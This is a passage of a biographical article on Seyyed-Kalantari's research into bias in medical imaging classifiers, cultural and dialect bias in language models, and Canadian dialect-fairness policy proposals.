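Shortcuts also help explain why a classifier may be fair at one hospital and unfair at the next. Lab Manager reported on a later *Nature Medicine* study by Gichoya, Haoran Zhang and others, in which gaps between groups reappeared when the researchers applied their models to patients from different hospitals. Zhang advised hospitals to test outside models on their own patients and, where they have enough data, to train their own. Seyyed-Kalantari was last author of a paper on the related problem of disclosure (Heming, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023), which covers the reporting of bias from both social and non-social factors.

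### From hospital research to York

By the time the race preprint appeared, Seyyed-Kalantari was an associate scientist at the Lunenfeld-Tanenbaum Research Institute, part of Sinai Health in Toronto. According to York University, she worked there on predicting the course of kidney cancer and, for both prostate and kidney cancer, on segmentation, which uses software to outline structures such as tumours. Both projects used three-dimensional CT and MRI scans.

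In 2022 she won a Banting Postdoctoral Fellowship, a Canadian national award, which would have taken her until 2024 to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where her former supervisor, Marzyeh Ghassemi, had already moved. Seyyed-Kalantari declined the fellowship and joined York University's Lassonde School of Engineering as an assistant professor. YFile's *Lassonde School of Engineering welcomes cohort of 19 faculty members* (2022), published on 29 September, lists her among the faculty who joined that fall.

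Sources differ on her present rank. Her Lassonde research page lists her as an associate professor, but her Vector Institute profile and main Lassonde profile list her as an assistant professor. The most recent dated source, York University's *How York's Responsible AI Lab leads with mentorship and impact* (November 2025), also describes her as an assistant professor, so any promotion probably came later.

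The York profile by Werb links her interest in diagnosis to a doctor's misdiagnosis of her while she was still working on optimization algorithms. It took two years to correct. She said the experience made her wish her research could help reduce patients' pain.

### The Responsible AI Lab

Seyyed-Kalantari founded the Responsible AI Lab at York in 2022. It studies the fairness of AI models, mainly in medicine at first and increasingly in language models. According to the lab, she has since received nearly $2 million in competitive research funding, including $1.38 million as lead investigator. By November 2025, twelve lab members, from an undergraduate to postdoctoral fellows, had won separate awards totaling more than $543,500.

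The lab's membership list, updated for fall 2026, has nine names. Salamata Konate, a postdoctoral researcher, works on making a model's decisions easier to explain. Hassan Hamidi, a doctoral student, uses computer-generated images to improve medical classifiers. Several of the newer members study language models.

The Vector Institute made Seyyed-Kalantari a faculty affiliate in 2023, according to CIFAR's profile of her. She received a Google Research Scholar Award in 2024 and a York University Research Award in 2025. Her Lassonde research page also lists a grant project, "Toward fair AI in Radiology via Google CXR (chest X-ray) foundation models". The Google award probably paid for it, though the page does not connect the two. In 2024 she helped organize a workshop on responsible language models at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI)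 in Vancouver.

### Chest X-rays as embeddings

Her most substantial recent work on medical images is about whether a classifier needs the image itself. A foundation model trained on a very large number of images can convert an X-ray into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes it. Training a small classifier on these embeddings takes much less storage and computing power than training on the images.

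*Embedding vs Image-Based AI* (Bahre, Hamidi and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers trained on embeddings with classifiers trained on images. Seyyed-Kalantari was the last author, and Andrew Sellergren of Google Health was a co-author. The embedding-based classifiers diagnosed disease at least as well as the image-based ones and were fairer. The team thought hospitals and researchers without powerful computers would benefit most.

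It is less clear why the embeddings were fairer. An earlier workshop version, *Fairness of AI Models in Vector Embedded Chest X-Ray Representations* (Bahre, Hamidi and colleagues, 2024), used MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert and suggested that embeddings might carry less information about patients' characteristics. *Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings* (2025) casts doubt on this explanation. It found that patients' age, sex, ethnicity and insurance type could be reliably predicted from embeddings of the same two collections, produced by two foundation models, including CXR Foundation. The embeddings may still contain less of this information than the images.

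The same researchers identified the numbers in each embedding that were most useful for predicting these characteristics, then altered or deleted them. Performance on the medical task hardly changed. The classifier may not have been using those numbers, or the remaining numbers may have held the same information in another form. Overall performance doesn't show which explanation is right, because it can stay the same while the gaps between groups grow or shrink.

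Foundation models are not fair in general, either. RSNA's *AI Chest X-Ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* describes a study by Ben Glocker's group, which also criticized the 2021 paper. The study found that a chest X-ray foundation model performed unevenly by race and sex and might be unsafe for clinical use. The advantage that Bahre and colleagues found may therefore depend on which foundation model produces the embeddings, and a hospital would still need to check the resulting classifier on its own patients.

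## Language models, dialects and public policy (2025–2026)

By 2025 Seyyed-Kalantari was studying which people language models serve badly, as she had done earlier with X-ray classifiers. A large language model (LLM) learns to produce and interpret language from huge amounts of text, most of it from a few dominant languages and cultures. One of her studies was about etiquette in Iran, where she had been a student.

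### Taarof

Taarof is the Persian system of ritual politeness, in which people often say something other than what they mean. At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver may tell the passenger, "Be my guest this time," but expect the passenger to insist on paying rather than say thank you and leave. Taarof can also be out of place. For example, if an employee brings everyone a traditional drink after a meeting, the chief executive should accept it, because refusing could seem disrespectful.

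In *We Politely Insist*, Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) introduced TaarofBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases) for this skill. Nikta Gohari Sadr of Brock University led the work, Ali Emami of Emory University was the senior author, and Seyyed-Kalantari was one of the other three authors. They presented the paper in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

The benchmark has 450 role-play scenarios on 12 topics, such as gifts and compliments, and about 70 percent of them call for taarof. The article mentions 100 original scenarios with two GPT-4 variations of each, but that would total only 300, so there were probably 150 originals. The model receives the setting, the roles and an opening line, and generates an open-ended reply. GPT-4 then assesses whether the reply fits the expected behaviour, which the team took from academic and cultural sources. On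 50 sampled replies, its assessments matched human ones 94 percent of the time.

| Share of appropriate replies | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

According to the abstract, the models scored "40-48% below native speakers". The gap is in percentage points and covers only scenarios that call for taarof, with prompts in English that name Iran as the setting. When the team put the same scenarios in Persian, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6 to 68.6 percent and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. The larger models had evidently learned a good deal about taarof that did not show in their responses to English prompts.

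A program that rates politeness classed 84.5 percent of Llama 3's replies as polite, but only 41.7 percent met Iranian expectations. GPT-4o did better when the user was a woman (43.6 percent) than a man (30.9 percent). The models also sometimes gave bad reasons for appropriate replies, such as justifying a correct offer to pay by saying that men should pay.

Sadr and colleagues then tried to teach taarof to the small Llama 3 model, which initially scored 37.2 percent on the test scenarios that call for it. Including twelve examples in the prompt raised the score to 57.6 percent, and training the model to imitate good replies raised it to 59.0 percent. Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, raised it to 79.5 percent. The model also improved from 63.0 to 70.4 percent on scenarios where taarof was out of place, so it had not simply learned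 to refuse everything.

The result looks close to the native speakers' 81.8 percent, but the test scenarios had the same format as the training ones, and GPT-4 wrote some of the training replies and also judged the results. Each scenario also ends after one reply, while real taarof goes back and forth. The other models were Claude 3.5 Haiku and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 adapted to Persian. All five models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

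### How a dialect comes to look toxic

Models can also misclassify friendly language as hostile. In Brock University's *Research tackles AI bias against Pidgin English* (2025), Brock computer scientist Blessing Ogbuokiri gives the example of "I wan chop. Come chop.", a Nigerian Pidgin invitation to share a meal. Ogbuokiri expects AI to give the words a negative meaning.

The error can start with the people who label the training data. A toxicity filter learns from posts marked as offensive or harmless. If the annotators don't know a dialect, they may mark harmless posts in it as offensive, and the filter then learns to associate the dialect's words and grammar with offensive content. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the evidence on African American English (AAE). In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech data were up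 to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in AAE. Annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to mark it as offensive. Critics of Seyyed-Kalantari's X-ray study had raised the same problem about doctors' labels.

Ghimire (2025) found in *How AI Fails* that one popular toxicity model scored AAE text 1.8 times as toxic as standard English on average. This difference can determine whether a website deletes a post. If the website deletes every post that scores above 0.50, a post in standard English that scores 0.30 stays up, but an AAE version that scores 1.8 times as high gets 0.54 and is deleted.

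UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds* describes a 2024 study in *Nature* in which language models assigned speakers of the dialect less prestigious jobs and more criminal convictions. The same models gave overwhelmingly positive descriptions of African Americans when asked about them directly.

People also write real hate speech in dialect, so exempting a dialect from moderation would not solve the problem. In *Language Choice in Nigerian Social Media Hate Speech*, Udeze and Voigt (2026) call for resources made specifically for Pidgin.

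### Testing the same sentence in two dialects

Bias is easier to test for in text than in X-rays, because a researcher can rewrite a sentence in another dialect and see whether the model's answer changes. Seyyed-Kalantari's group did this in a preliminary study, Hassan, Khattak and Seyyed-Kalantari's *Dialectic Preference Bias in Large Language Models*, published in 2025. They took 5,000 tweets in AAE, had GPT-4o-mini translate them into Standard American English, and asked four models whether each version was positive, neutral or negative. Their measure was the share of tweets that kept their label:

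Dialectic group invariance = tweets with the same label in both dialects / all tweets

The models scored between 0.72 and 0.79, so 21 to 28 percent of the labels changed. Llama 3.1 labeled 3,101 of the AAE tweets negative, then labeled 601 of these neutral or positive after translation. But the translator changed more than the dialect. In one published example, it turned an insult into "don't be so difficult", which would make a tweet sound less negative in any dialect.

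*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (Wu, Emami and colleagues, 2026), with Seyyed-Kalantari as last author, dealt with much of this problem. The team translated each tweet into standard English and then back into AAE. Most of what the first translation lost is also missing from the back-translation, so if a model gives the back-translation the same label as the original tweet, the loss probably didn't matter. Among the tweets that passed this check, 13 to 48 percent, depending on the model, got a different label in standard English. The team tested six models with openly available weights, but not the leading commercial systems.

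The group also gave the models text in AAE and compared how well they predicted a continuation in each dialect. All six predicted the standard version better. This may be partly because Google's Gemini wrote the standard versions, while the AAE versions came from real tweets. The models differed more when they had to choose between two continuations. Phi-4 chose standard English 59.9 percent of the time, but Gemma-3 chose AAE 63.4 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 showed almost no preference.

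To reduce the bias, Wu and colleagues used activation steering, which alters a model's internal calculations as it runs and needs no retraining. They identified how those calculations differ between the two dialects, then pushed the model toward the AAE pattern. On separate test items, Phi-4 chose the AAE continuation 58.3 percent of the time, up from 39.3 percent. Steering worked better than prompting or light retraining on all six models, but even the best model changed its sentiment label for about one tweet in seven.

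### The Nigerian Pidgin network

*CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks* (Brooks, 2025) announced the project "Mitigating Dialect Bias" on 19 November 2025. Seyyed-Kalantari and Ogbuokiri co-direct it. The other members are Wenhu Chen of the University of Waterloo, Collins Nnalue Udanor and Thomas-Michael Emeka Chukwumezie of the University of Nigeria, and Deborah Damilola Adeyemo of the University of Ibadan. The network receives $700,000 over two years, and Canada's International Development Research Centre shares the cost.

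The members plan to build the first bias and safety benchmarks for Nigerian Pidgin and free tools for auditing models and reducing bias. A citizen network in Nigeria will help evaluate the data and models. Seyyed-Kalantari told Brooks that this makes the project "locally rooted" and that she wants it to bring "actual positive changes" for people who use LLMs in Africa. As of March 2026, CIFAR's *Mitigating Dialect Bias* listed the network's aims and members but no results. Wu and colleagues' findings concern AAE, so they don't show how models treat Pidgin.

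Other researchers have started to fill that gap. *Wazobia Eval* (2026) is a benchmark for emotion, sarcasm and cultural reasoning in Pidgin. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University studied prejudice more directly in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026). They wrote 260 sets of sentences with the same meaning in Standard American English, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They then measured how strongly ten models linked each version to words such as "reliable" or "shady" when the writer was a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. Speakers of the two Nigerian varieties share a nationality and a racial identity, but the varieties differ in prestige, so comparing them helps separate prejudice against a people from prejudice against a low-status way of writing. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how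 AI judges you?* (2026), the two researchers found that models can associate different dialects with different stereotypes.

Newer models seem to understand Nigerian languages much better. *NaijaFacts* (2026) compared models' answers to questions about Britain and the United States asked in English and in four Nigerian languages, including Pidgin. In the Nigerian languages, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 scored between 6 points lower and 3 points higher than in English, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 scored 28 to 32 points lower, losing about two thirds of their correct answers. These are averages over all four languages, so the result for Pidgin alone could differ. A model can also understand Pidgin perfectly and still rate its speakers as less reliable, so the network's planned tests would be useful even for the strongest models.

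### A dialect fairness framework for Canada

In September 2026 the Canadian Science Policy Centre published two editorials that Seyyed-Kalantari co-wrote. Seyyed-Kalantari and Mohanna (2026), in *Inclusive AI*, propose a Canadian Dialect Fairness Framework with four parts:

- national benchmarks that cover, among others, Indigenous varieties of English, regional speech and the dialects of Canadian French
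- mandatory audits of AI systems in high-impact uses, including healthcare, education, employment, legal services and government
- a duty on developers to report the linguistic make-up of their training data, their test results by dialect and known limitations
- continuous monitoring, with the affected communities helping to define bias and assess harm

The evidence they cite supports the claim that dialect bias exists, but it doesn't show much about the extent of that bias in Canada. Most of it concerns AAE, as they acknowledge. The study they cite as "Fourghan et al." appears to be the preliminary test by Hassan and colleagues, which used models from 2024. Nothing they cite measures how current models treat, for example, Indigenous English or Acadian French. This is a good reason to build the benchmarks first. The case for mandatory audits would be stronger once those benchmarks had shown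 where the problems are.

Seyyed-Kalantari and Mohanna also argue that Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire for automated government decisions, does not explicitly require departments to consider dialect. The May 2026 version of the official description, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, covers measures to reduce bias and a system's performance for people with a range of "personal and intersectional identity factors", but doesn't mention dialect. A department could still consider dialect under those headings.

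Adding a question would be easy, as the questionnaire has already grown from 51 risk questions to 65. But one more question alone would rarely move a system to a stricter impact level, because the risk questions carry 169 points in total, an average of 2.6 each, and each of the four levels spans about 42 points. The assessment covers only federal departments, so the audits that the editorial calls for at private employers and hospitals would need a separate legal basis.

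An auditor would also have to decide what counts as a dialect. *Does Generative AI speak Nigerian-Pidgin?* (Adelani, Doğruöz and colleagues) distinguishes Naija, which has about 120 million speakers, from West African Pidgin English, which the BBC uses for its news in several countries. A benchmark made from BBC articles could therefore miss problems that Naija speakers face. Generating test sentences by machine would be cheaper than collecting them, but *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) found that models misuse the dialect's grammar and repeat stereotypes about its speakers.

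Fair treatment is harder to define for a model's replies than for its judgments. Few people would defend rating a job applicant lower because of dialect. But when Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues surveyed Black Americans for *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, respondents tended to want models to use mainstream English by default in formal settings and to let users choose when AAE was appropriate. An audit that marked every mainstream English reply to an AAE speaker as biased would go against those wishes. Seyyed-Kalantari and Mohanna propose audits of both decisions and "conversational quality", and the two need different standards.

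The method is less of an obstacle, because Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke have already developed a framework for checking whether chatbots serve speakers of different dialects equally well. It won a FAccT prize (*Announcing Best Paper Awards*, 2025). Auditors can submit matched sentences, so they don't have to record the dialect or ethnicity of real users, whereas checks on medical AI require knowing each patient's group.

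### Canadian support for AI governance in Africa

In the second editorial, *Canadian Leadership for Inclusive AI Governance in the Global South* (2026), Mohanna, Ogbuokiri and Seyyed-Kalantari ask Canada to support AI governance in Africa, starting with dialect benchmarks and training for local experts. Many African countries are adopting systems built mainly on Western data. The three argue that without people who can audit those systems, communities may be unable to identify or correct the harm they cause. They present the CIFAR network as an early example of the support they want from Canada. The editorial discloses that two of them direct that network, so they have a professional interest in the funding they recommend.

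Mohanna and colleagues write that the extent of AI bias against African English dialects "remains unknown". That is too strong, given Abdullah and Orji's study of housing decisions, published the same month, though most other uses remain untested. Mohanna and colleagues also predict gains for Canadian trade and diplomacy, without offering figures or comparable cases. Their argument about local expertise doesn't depend on those gains. The Centre has published no reply alongside either editorial.

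### Dialect bias as AI safety

The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) uses the term "AI safety" more broadly than researchers who use it mainly for the prevention of catastrophes, such as people losing control of very capable systems. The federal government launched the institute in November 2024 with $50 million, and Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, put its research programme at $27 million. CIFAR runs the programme, whose first two networks deal with dialect bias and AI-generated evidence in courts, both harms that present systems can cause in ordinary use. CIFAR has also publicized a call for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend.

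Developers often train chatbots to be helpful and avoid harm by using a reward model, which scores possible replies according to human preferences. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models matched human preferences less often for texts in African American Language, by an average of 4 percentage points, and often scored these texts lower than their mainstream English versions. Training with a reward model can therefore teach a chatbot to disfavour the dialect.

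Seyyed-Kalantari discusses bias, representation and access to AI in the editorials and in her comments on the network. She takes no position there on catastrophic risks or on how governments should regulate the most capable models.
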